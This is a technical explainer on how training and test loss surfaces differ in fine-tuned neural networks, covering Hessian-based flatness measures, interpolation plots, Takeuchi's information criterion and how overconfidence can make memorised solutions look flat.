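# Training and Test Loss Landscapes in Fine-Tuning: When Flat, Low-Loss Regions Fail to Generalise

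## What training and test loss surfaces are and how they are drawn

A neural network's loss landscape, or loss surface, is its loss as a function of its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts a set of examples. Researchers study these surfaces to find out why networks with equally low loss on their training data can differ in how well they do on new data.

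For a dataset $D$ of $|D|$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$, the loss at weights $\theta$ is an average:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong.

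The training loss is this average over the training examples. The held-out loss, or test loss, is the same average over examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss at the same weights. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) uses the term differently, for the drop in test accuracy when a network is trained on large batches of examples instead of small ones. That gap compares two networks on the same dataset.

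Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large, general dataset and trains it further on a smaller one for a single task. In a typical case, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019, *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*) fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model whose large version has 345 million weights. They trained it for three to five passes over datasets of labelled sentences, such as pairs marked as paraphrases or not. With so many weights and comparatively few examples, many settings of the weights reach a low training loss, and the training loss alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

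### One set of weights, two surfaces

The loss $L$ depends on the dataset as well as the weights. Changing the examples can raise or lower the surface at every point, although the weights, which are the coordinates, stay the same. A network therefore has a different loss surface for each dataset, including its training set and its test set.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained three models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: one on all 60,000 training images, one on 10% of them and one on 1%. They then plotted the loss over a slice of weight space containing all three models, once with the 1% sample and once with the full training set. On the surface for the 1% sample, all three models have low loss, so someone with only that sample would see three equally good solutions. On the surface for the full set, only the model trained on all the images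 has low loss.

The population loss, which is the expected loss over the distribution the data comes from, defines a third surface that cannot be computed. The held-out loss estimates it from a finite sample, so the test surface also has sampling noise. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) sketch training and validation loss as two curves over one axis of weights, and point out that a local optimum of the training loss need not be a local optimum of the validation loss.

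### Flatness and the Hessian

Flatness describes how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. To make it exact, take a minimum $\theta^*$ and a small step $\delta$ away from it, and expand the loss to second order:

$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\nabla L(\theta^*)^{T}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ contains the slope with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term is also zero and the rise in loss is $\tfrac12\delta^{T}H\delta$.

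The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along one of them. If the step has length $c_i$ along the $i$-th direction, the loss rises by $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i c_i^2$. This sum is commonly summarised by the largest eigenvalue or the trace. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, gives the worst case, since a step of length $r$ raises the loss by at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}r^2$. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, gives the average case, since adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ on average.

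Plots along the steepest direction and along a random direction can give very different impressions of the same minimum. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the Hessian of its loss at the minimum has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero. A step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss by 0.5, while a step of the same length in a random direction raises it by 0.0000005 on average. Real networks show the same pattern, but less extremely. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around the sharp solutions in their experiments and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole space, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

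The full Hessian of a large model is too big to write out. For BERT-large, it would have more than $10^{17}$ entries. As a substitute for $\lambda_{\max}$, Keskar and colleagues searched for the highest loss in a small box around each solution. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for forecasting the result of a fine-tuning run from a short trial, adds Gaussian noise to the weights several times and averages the rise in loss. The paper's stated reason is that trace estimates are unstable and require too much computation for large language models, though for small noise this average is itself proportional to the trace. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue and warns that other works define it differently. A claim that a minimum is flat is therefore incomplete without the measure and the dataset.

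The curvature of a loss surface also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes how much a step of fixed size affects the loss, and therefore the curvature. To account for this, measures such as adaptive sharpness scale the step to the size of the weights.

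A basin is a region of weights in which a straight line between any two points crosses no barrier, which is a rise in loss above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. Fan and colleagues define a basin by a threshold instead. They start at a minimum, move outwards along random straight lines until the training loss passes a fixed value (0.1 in most of their experiments), and count everything inside that edge as the basin.

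### Lines, planes and random directions

A surface over millions of dimensions does not fit on paper, so every drawing is a slice. The simplest slice is the interpolation path between two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of the same architecture:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B$$

For each value of $\alpha$, one computes the mixed weights, loads them into the network and measures its average loss on the training set and on the held-out set, without any further training. The network is model A at $\alpha=0$ and model B at $\alpha=1$, and values outside that range extend the line past the two models. Keskar and colleagues used values from $-1$ to $2$, which shows the loss on both sides of each model.

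For fine-tuning, the natural line runs from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. Hao and colleagues plotted the loss along it at 40 points, with $\alpha$ from $-4$ to $4$. They moved only BERT's own weights and kept the small task-specific layers on top at their final values, so $\alpha=0$ is the pretrained BERT with a trained classifier rather than the exact model from which fine-tuning began.

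Three models define a plane. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, give the usual recipe for weight vectors $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The first axis points from $w_1$ to $w_2$. The second points from $w_1$ towards $w_3$, minus whatever part of that arrow already lies along the first:

$$u=w_2-w_1,\qquad v=(w_3-w_1)-\frac{\langle w_3-w_1,\,w_2-w_1\rangle}{\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert^2}\,(w_2-w_1)$$

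Dividing each by its length gives $\hat u=u/\lVert u\rVert$ and $\hat v=v/\lVert v\rVert$, two perpendicular arrows of length one (an orthonormal basis). Every point of the drawing is then a full set of weights:

$$P(x,y)=w_1+x\,\hat u+y\,\hat v$$

Because the basis is orthonormal, a centimetre on the page stands for the same distance in weight space in every direction. A grid of 40 by 40 points requires evaluating 1,600 networks on both the training and test sets. The plot shows the loss only for networks whose weights lie in the plane. Izmailov and colleagues projected the other steps of a training run onto such a plane, and cautioned that the colour at a projected point does not show the loss of the network at that step.

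Hao and colleagues instead used planes whose first axis was the direction of fine-tuning on the task and whose second was the direction of fine-tuning on another dataset, rescaled to the same length. They found that the two directions were already orthogonal, so leaving out the subtraction used to make them so did little harm.

When there is only one model, the axes have to come from somewhere else, and the usual choice is two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$:

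$$f(\alpha,\beta)=L(\theta^*+\alpha\,\delta+\beta\,\eta)$$

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed how badly the units problem can distort comparisons between models. They trained an image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 and drew the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. They then switched on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, and the picture reversed, although the small-batch solution had the better test error both times. The apparent sharpness followed the size of the weights. Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales each filter of the random direction (the weights feeding one output unit or channel) to the length of the matching filter in the model:

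$$d_{i,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{i,j}\rVert$$

After this step, differences in sharpness between the solutions were much subtler, and they lined up with test error.

The main weakness of random directions remains after filter normalisation. The curvatures in such a plot are weighted averages of all the curvatures of the full surface, as Li and colleagues explain, so a few steep directions can be hidden among many flat ones. The plot also depends on which directions were drawn, a limitation that *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) calls significant. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an expected cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which for BERT-large is roughly 0.00004. If the test minimum lies in one particular direction from the training minimum, a random slice will almost certainly miss it. Lines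 and planes through actual models are therefore better for comparing training and test surfaces, because their directions are chosen for a reason.

### Comparing the two surfaces fairly

The training and test losses have to be computed at the same points in weight space, because the generalisation gap is the difference between them at fixed weights. Centring each surface on its own lowest point would make the two minima coincide in the plot and hide any displacement between them. Choosing new random directions for the second dataset would produce two unrelated slices, and the difference between their losses would not be the generalisation gap.

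Training and test error can lead to different conclusions even when measured at the same points. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied a partly trained network, finished training the copies with the examples in different orders, and measured error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between them. They treated a rise in error of up to two percentage points as noise and a larger rise as a barrier. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, copies made from epoch 28 onwards (16% of the way through training) had no barrier between them in test error, but there was a barrier in training error for every copying epoch they tried.

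Some plotting choices can create a mismatch between the training and test surfaces that is not in the data, or hide one that is. The most common is the choice of what to plot on the vertical axis. Error rate only counts wrong answers, whereas loss also depends on confidence. A probability of 0.01 on the correct answer gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 0.0001 gives 9.2, but each counts as one error. A model's held-out loss can therefore get much worse while its error surface stays level. Published comparisons often mix loss and error rate.

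| Work | Slice | Training quantity | Held-out quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Line between small- and large-batch solutions | Loss and accuracy | Loss and accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Line between small- and large-batch solutions | Loss and accuracy | Loss and accuracy |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Plane through three points of a training run | Loss plus a penalty on large weights | Error rate |
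| Frankle and colleagues | Line between two copies of a network | Error rate | Error rate |
| Hao and colleagues | Line and plane from the pretrained weights | Loss | Error rate |

The penalty in the third row adds a bowl centred on zero weights to the training surface but not the test surface, so the two would differ in shape even if they were computed on identical data.

A small held-out set can shift the test surface slightly without making it rough. At 80% accuracy, 300 examples give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Every point on the surface is measured on the same 300 examples, so neighbouring points share this error.

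Hao and colleagues spread 40 points from $-4$ to $4$, about 0.2 apart. Only five of them fall between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, so the plot could miss a narrow ridge between two points. The range also affects how flat a surface looks, because any smooth minimum looks level over a small enough range. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) calls the choice of range "somewhat arbitrary".

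Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs with a running mean and variance collected during training. Interpolated weights were never trained, so they have no such statistics, and using statistics collected for other weights can raise the training and test loss for reasons unrelated to the weights themselves. Izmailov and colleagues recompute the statistics for their averaged weights with one extra pass over the data. Li and colleagues interpolate the statistics along with the weights on lines between models, and hold the batch-normalisation parameters constant in their two-dimensional plots. BERT does not have this problem because it computes its normalisation statistics afresh for each example.

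### The usual argument for flat minima

Many writers credit Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) with the idea that flat minima generalise well. In the most common justification, the test surface is a copy of the training surface, shifted sideways by some vector $s$. Training stops at the training minimum $\theta^*$, which is no longer the minimum on the test surface. The test loss there depends on how steeply the valley rises over the distance $s$, so the shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one.

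Saha (2026), in *ZENITH*, a paper on automatic learning-rate schedules, sets this out in full. If the copy is exact, the test loss at $\theta^*$ equals the training loss at a point displaced by $s$, and the second-order expansion gives

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)-L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12\,s^{T}Hs\le\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

For a shift of length 0.1, the gap can be at most 0.5 if the largest eigenvalue is 100, and at most 0.005 if it is 1. Saha also reports that, among image classifiers trained from scratch, those in flatter minima had higher test accuracy. The best of them also had lower training loss, so flatness may not fully explain the higher accuracy.

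The derivation assumes that the training and test loss surfaces have the same shape and that the shift between them is small. Saha infers the first assumption from the training and test data coming from the same distribution, and does not measure it. The shift must be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold and for flatness to matter. The increase in test loss grows with the square of the shift, so a shift ten times as large cancels the benefit of a minimum a hundred times as flat.

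Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, make the same-shape assumption easier to see by doing without it. They expand the test loss around its own nearby minimum, $\theta_{\text{test}}$, and obtain

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\approx L_{\text{test}}(\theta_{\text{test}})+\tfrac12\,s^{T}C_{\text{test}}\,s$$

where $C_{\text{test}}$ is the Hessian of the test loss. The curvature that does the damage belongs to the test surface, and training never sees it. A flat training surface helps only so far as the two curvatures agree, and in their experiments the test curvature was larger than the training curvature for one network and smaller for another. The first term is a separate cost. Even the lowest nearby point of the test surface may lie well above the training minimum, and no amount of flatness removes that difference. The direction of the shift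 matters too, since only curvature along $s$ enters the formula. As $s$ is unknown during training, Bradley and colleagues conclude that low curvature in all directions is the safest aim.

He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, give a way to check the assumption that the training and test loss surfaces have the same shape. They remove the difference in height between the two minima, shift one surface by a vector $\delta$, and record the largest remaining difference between the surfaces within a given radius. A value of zero means the surfaces then match exactly within that radius. On image classifiers, a suitable shift made the training and test curves match closely along the directions they tried.

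Both assumptions are less likely to hold in fine-tuning. The training set is small, so sampling alone can move the minimum further, and the held-out data may come from a different source. The same-shape assumption is least reliable where the training examples leave some direction in weight space unconstrained. There the training Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so the formula predicts no increase in loss from any shift along that direction, even if the held-out loss rises steeply.

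## A two-parameter model in which a flat direction ruins prediction

A linear regression with two weights is small enough to work out by hand, and it can still go badly wrong in a direction where the training loss barely changes. The model predicts

$$\hat y=a\,x_1+b\,x_2$$

and its loss is the average squared error. Suppose the true weights are $a=1$ and $b=0$, so that $x_2$ has nothing to do with the answer. The training set has four examples, one for each combination of $x_1=\pm1$ and $x_2=\pm0.1$. Every label contains noise of $+0.2$ or $-0.2$, and by bad luck the noise equals $2x_2$ on all four examples. If a fair coin decides the sign of the noise each time, one training set in 16 comes out like this.

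The two inputs are uncorrelated, so this noise does not disturb $a$, and training finds its correct value. With $a=1$, the error on each training example is $(b-2)\,x_2$. On test examples with the same inputs and noise-free labels, the error is $b\,x_2$. The two losses are therefore

$$L_{\text{train}}(b)=0.01\,(b-2)^2,\qquad L_{\text{test}}(b)=0.01\,b^2$$

As $b$ goes from 0 to 2, the training loss falls from 0.04 to 0 and the test loss rises from 0 to 0.04. Both losses are shallow parabolas in $b$, identical except that one is shifted by 2. Fresh noise in the test labels would raise the average test loss by 0.04 everywhere without changing its shape.

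Now suppose the test examples have $x_2=\pm1$ instead of $\pm0.1$. The test loss becomes $b^2$, which is 4 at the fitted weight. Every prediction is off by 2, although the true answers are only $1$ and $-1$. The training loss gives no sign of this error, because moving $b$ by 1 from its fitted value raises the training loss by just 0.01.

If the training inputs are instead $x_2=\pm1$, with the same noise of $\pm0.2$, the noise is 0.2 times the input. The training loss is then $(b-0.2)^2$, so the fitted $b$ is 0.2.

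| | Trained on $x_2=\pm0.1$ | Trained on $x_2=\pm1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along $b$ | 0.02 | 2 |
| Fitted $b$ (true value 0) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Test loss on inputs like the training inputs | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Test loss on $x_2=\pm1$ | 4 | 0.04 |

The valley in the left column is a hundred times flatter, but this makes no difference to the loss on data from the same source. The usual argument for flat minima takes the shift between the two surfaces as given, but in this regression the shift depends on the curvature. The shift is 2 in the flat valley and 0.2 in the steep one, so the quadratic formula gives the same increase in test loss for both, $\tfrac12\cdot0.02\cdot2^2=\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot0.2^2=0.04$. The larger shift becomes harmful once the inputs change, because the new inputs change the curvature while the weight stays where it was.

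If $x_2$ were 0 on every training example, the training loss would not depend on $b$. Gradient descent would then leave $b$ at its pretrained value. Any error in that value would affect predictions on inputs with a nonzero $x_2$, and the fine-tuning data could not correct it.

Gradient descent also moves slowly along a nearly flat direction, so the test loss takes many steps to grow. Starting from $b=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent reaches $b=0.36$ after 100 steps and $b=1.73$ after 1,000. Between those two points, the test loss on $x_2=\pm1$ rises from 0.13 to 3.0, while the training loss falls only from 0.027 to 0.0007. A short fine-tuning run may therefore stop before it has fitted much noise in the flat directions.

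### Takeuchi's criterion

The training set above was an unlucky draw. Takeuchi's information criterion, which the statistician Kei Takeuchi published in 1976, estimates the generalisation gap averaged over all draws:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C\,H^{-1})}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $H$ is the Hessian, and $C=\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{T}]$ is the gradient covariance, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples. Both matrices are defined over the true data distribution and evaluated at the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise expected loss.

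The formula follows from a short argument:

1. At $\theta^*$ the gradient averaged over the whole distribution is zero. Averaged over $n$ training examples it is some leftover vector $g$, with covariance $C/n$.
2. Training moves the weights until the training gradient is zero, which takes a step of about $-H^{-1}g$. The step is long where the curvature is low.
3. This step raises the expected loss by $\tfrac12g^{T}H^{-1}g$ and lowers the training loss by the same amount.
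4. The gap is the sum of the two halves, $g^{T}H^{-1}g$, and its average is $\mathrm{Tr}(CH^{-1})/n$.

In the regression, with noise that is independent of the inputs, the entries for $b$ are $C=0.0016$ and $H=0.02$ when $x_2=\pm0.1$, and $C=0.16$ and $H=2$ when $x_2=\pm1$. The ratio $C/H$ is 0.08 in both cases, because making $x_2$ smaller reduces the gradient variance and the curvature by the same factor. With four training examples, $b$ therefore contributes $0.08/4=0.02$ to the expected gap in both cases.

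When $C=H$, the cancellation is complete and the trace is that of the identity matrix, which equals the number of weights $d$. The expected gap is then $d/n$, which is Hirotugu Akaike's older criterion. A model with 100 weights and 10,000 training examples has an expected gap of 0.01, regardless of the valley's width. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) notes that $C=H$ holds when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the model's distribution matches that of the data. Squared error is a log-likelihood only up to a scale factor, which is why the regression gives a constant ratio of 0.08 instead of 1.

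Thomas and colleagues also give a case where nothing cancels, in which the mean of a set of numbers is estimated by minimising half the squared error. The Hessian is 1 whatever the numbers are, while $C$ is their variance. Spreading the numbers ten times as widely therefore makes the gap a hundred times as large, but any measure that uses only the Hessian has the same value for both datasets.

The criterion assumes that test data come from the same source as the training data. If they do not, the rise in expected loss in step 3 has to use the curvature on the new data, $H_{\text{new}}$, while the step itself still depends on the old one. The average rise is then

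$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H_{\text{new}}\,H^{-1}C\,H^{-1}\right)$$

and the curvature no longer cancels. For the regression trained on $x_2=\pm0.1$, the average rise from errors in $b$ is 0.01 on similar inputs and 1 on inputs of $\pm1$. The unlucky draw was four times worse than this average in both cases.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Flatness After All?* by considering errors in the weights. When $C=H$ and there is no weight decay, the expected squared distance between the fitted and the best weights is about $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1})/n$, so sharper minima give more accurate weights. They infer that the best minimum for transfer to a new task depends on how similar the two tasks' curvature matrices are.

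*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far this carries over to real networks. The researchers trained three kinds of image classifier under many different settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed measures such as sharpness from the original data, then checked how well each one ranked the models by generalisation gap on clean test images and on corrupted or perturbed copies. Measures that ranked the models well on clean images did not reliably do so on the altered ones. Some kinds of measure that had tracked the clean gap only weakly did better on the altered images, where sharpness was still among the more useful single measures. Flatness can therefore still help predict generalisation when the inputs change. The regression is the worst case because the change fell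 entirely on the flattest direction.

### Where the criterion fails for large networks

The derivation needs a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, and large networks have neither. Swapping two hidden units gives different weights with identical predictions, so every minimum has many copies. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) estimates that at least 96% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero or close to it for VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 million weights. Inverting such a matrix means dividing by numbers near zero, so a small amount of gradient noise in those directions can dominate the result.

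Thomas and colleagues dealt with this by discarding every eigenvalue below a fixed fraction of the largest and inverting the rest. This makes the sum finite, but it also drops the flattest directions, where a change of inputs can do the most harm.

Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion on networks small enough to compute the matrices exactly. They trained five architectures on three image datasets, with the images shrunk to 7 by 7 grey pixels. The criterion, computed on test data, followed the gap closely across architectures, datasets and settings. The trace of the Hessian, also computed on test data, followed it much less well.

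Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a larger test, with more than 5,000 models, 12 architectures and four datasets. They argue that the criterion is justified only near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that training hardly changes its internal features and it behaves like a linear model in its weights. There the loss has a unique minimum and the assumptions of the derivation hold. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough measure of closeness to this regime. Calculating the criterion exactly for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would have taken about 200 terabytes of memory, so they used the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(C)/\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ instead for the full comparison. The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, is the covariance the gradients would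 have if the labels were drawn from the model's own predictions, and it can be used in place of $H$.

| Network and data | Weights per training example | Pearson correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.766 |
| Three-layer linear network with skip connections, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.898 |
| Six-layer network, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.425 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 269 | 0.763 |
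| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.933 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.983 |

The full criterion also gave a negative correlation in the top row, −0.679, so the approximation did not cause the failure there. The number of weights does not fully explain it either, because the linear network has just as few weights per example and a correlation of 0.898. Naganuma and colleagues call a high ratio necessary but not sufficient. The larger networks also differ from the small ones in architecture and data, and the table does not separate these influences. All the models were trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation, which most practical image classifiers use.

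Naganuma and colleagues estimated the criterion from validation data, which can also be used to measure the held-out loss directly. They report one use for the criterion, which is deciding early which training settings to discard. In a single comparison, with ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, selecting by the criterion kept the setting that turned out best, whereas selecting by validation loss led to the third best.

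None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a pretrained model. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights less than training from scratch does, so it may be closer to the linear regime, but these results do not show whether it is close enough.

### What training data can reveal about the gap

It would be more useful to estimate the gap from the training data alone. Shoham and colleagues split it into two factors and show that training data give a good estimate of only one of them. They start from an observation by Thomas and colleagues that $C$ and $H$ soon become closely aligned during training and differ mainly in scale, so that $C\approx\alpha H$ for some number $\alpha$. With weight decay of strength $\kappa$, a penalty of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights, the criterion becomes

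$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\approx\frac{\alpha}{n}\,\mathrm{rank}_\kappa(H),\qquad \mathrm{rank}_\kappa(H)=\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H(H+\kappa I)^{-1}\right)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

The sum is the soft rank of the Hessian. A direction adds almost 1 to it if its curvature is far above $\kappa$ and almost nothing if its curvature is far below $\kappa$, so the soft rank is roughly the number of directions that the data determine more strongly than the weight decay does.

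Setting $\kappa=0.02$ in the regression adds a penalty of $0.01b^2$. The flat version has curvature 0.02 along $b$ and contributes 0.5 to the soft rank. The penalty halves its fitted weight from 2 to 1, and the test loss on $x_2=\pm1$ drops from 4 to 1. The steep version contributes 0.99, and its weight falls only from 0.2 to 0.198. Weight decay acts mostly on flat directions, which is why flatness can lower the expected gap when weight decay is used. Without weight decay, every direction with any curvature contributes 1, so the soft rank equals the ordinary rank.

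The factor $\alpha$ is the ratio of the model's error to its uncertainty. For a classifier that outputs a vector of probabilities $\hat y$, with the correct answer $y$ written as a vector of zeros and a single 1, Shoham and colleagues define

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,1-\lVert\hat y\rVert^2\,]}$$

The denominator is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. A calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities match how often it is right, has $\alpha=1$.

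Consider a two-class model that gives probability 0.99 to the correct class on every training example. Its $\alpha$ on the training set is 0.01. On a test set it is just as confident but wrong on one example in ten, so its uncertainty is unchanged, its error is about a thousand times larger, and its $\alpha$ is 9.9. Shoham and colleagues prove more generally that if the model's probability for the correct class is within $\epsilon$ of 1 on every training example, then $\alpha$ on the training set is at most $2\epsilon$. The more the model overfits, the closer the training value gets to zero, while mistakes on test data raise the true value. A very low training value can therefore indicate that an estimate from training data is unreliable, but it isn't enough to calculate the true value.

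To test the soft rank, Shoham and colleagues trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on three datasets of images, again shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples and a wide range of weight decay. They estimated curvature from the training set, using $F$ in place of $H$, and compared the models' ranking on each measure with their ranking by generalisation gap. They scored the agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

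| Measure from training data | Kendall correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order, leaving ties aside |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Soft rank, cheaper block-by-block approximation | 0.78 | 89% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The largest eigenvalue, the most common definition of sharpness, predicted the gap little better than chance. Some of the soft rank's advantage may come from the weight decay itself. Weight decay varied over seven orders of magnitude between runs and appears directly in the soft rank, and stronger weight decay tends to shrink the gap anyway. The soft rank predicted the gap less well among the models that overfitted most, as we would expect from the argument about $\alpha$.

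### Overconfidence as a cause of flatness

A model can also reach a flat region by becoming more confident, without learning anything new. Take a two-class classifier with a single output, and let the margin $m$ be that output, signed so that a positive value means the right answer. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose the margin is 1 on a training example and $-1$ on a misclassified test example. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 or 10 multiplies both margins by the same factor and changes none of the classifier's decisions.

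| Scale | Probability of the right answer, training example | Training loss | Curvature of the loss in the output | Loss on the misclassified test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 10.00 |

On the training example, the loss and curvature both approach zero as the scale grows. On the test example, the loss grows by almost one unit for each additional unit of scale, but the curvature still approaches zero because the logistic loss has the same curvature at $m$ and $-m$. The test surface is steep but nearly straight, so even a Hessian computed on the test data would make this model look flat. Detecting the rise in test loss requires measuring the slope or the loss itself.

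If the classifier is right with margin 1 on 90% of test examples and wrong with margin $-1$ on the rest, its average test loss is 0.41 at scale 1, 0.51 at scale 5 and 1.00 at scale 10. The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the scale is about 2.2 and the model's 90% confidence equals its accuracy. As the scale grows, the test error rate stays at 10%, and the training loss keeps falling if every training example is classified correctly.

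This scaling changes the probabilities and therefore the test loss, unlike the rescaling of neighbouring layers in a ReLU network. The flattening also depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, as in the regression, the curvature along a weight of a linear model depends on the inputs, not on how well the model fits. *Flatland* (2026) proves that under squared error the curvature of a network's last layer has a lower bound that further training cannot remove.

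Granziol extends the argument to deep networks. When the cross-entropy loss is low, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential factor that shrinks as the model grows more confident. The exponential factor shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so large weights and a low loss tend to go with low curvature. Granziol therefore predicts that weight decay will make solutions sharper even where it helps them generalise.

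He first tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, using 45,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. The loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and any difference in curvature has to come from the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to only 30 more validation images classified correctly, so this experiment is better evidence about curvature than about generalisation. A network with one hidden layer gave a clearer result. Weight decay raised its accuracy on held-out digits from 94.4% to 96.7%, and the size of its Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) from 0.12 to 0.16. Logit normalisation can remove this effect from a comparison by fixing the size of a model's outputs before sharpness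 is measured.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, turn the same mechanism into a theorem. They take $n$ evenly spaced inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and give them any labels whatever, including random ones. For every confidence level $\gamma$, they construct a network that fits all the labels with margin $\gamma$ and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

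$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

For ten inputs, this expression is 0.045 at $\gamma=10$ and 0.000004 at $\gamma=20$. A network that has memorised pure noise can therefore lie in an arbitrarily flat region. By contrast, earlier work had shown that under squared error, every solution that fits noisy labels exactly in the same kind of network must be sharp.

Ordinary training can find such solutions. Qiao and Wang gave ten inputs coin-flip labels and trained a network with 20 hidden units by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, for 100,000 steps. The best possible prediction was a probability of one half everywhere, with an expected loss of 0.693. Instead, the probabilities the network assigned to the training labels approached one, and both its training loss and its largest Hessian eigenvalue went towards zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate $\eta$ often settles where that eigenvalue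 is near $2/\eta$, here 2.

The paper also gives conditions under which flat solutions do generalise. In the simplest case, if the outputs are bounded and the norm of the weight vector grows more slowly than the number of examples, the generalisation gap shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The proof doesn't use flatness, so it supports weight decay more than flat minima.

Qiao and Wang prove that low curvature limits how sharply the learned function can bend between the leftmost and rightmost inputs with a margin below some threshold, meaning inputs on which the model is still unsure. The limit is tightest in the middle of that range and weakens towards its ends. It also weakens as the threshold rises, in proportion to one over the curvature in the table of scales above. That factor is about 5 at a margin of 1, 150 at a margin of 5 and 22,000 at a margin of 10, so the theorem places almost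 no limit on a model that is confident everywhere.

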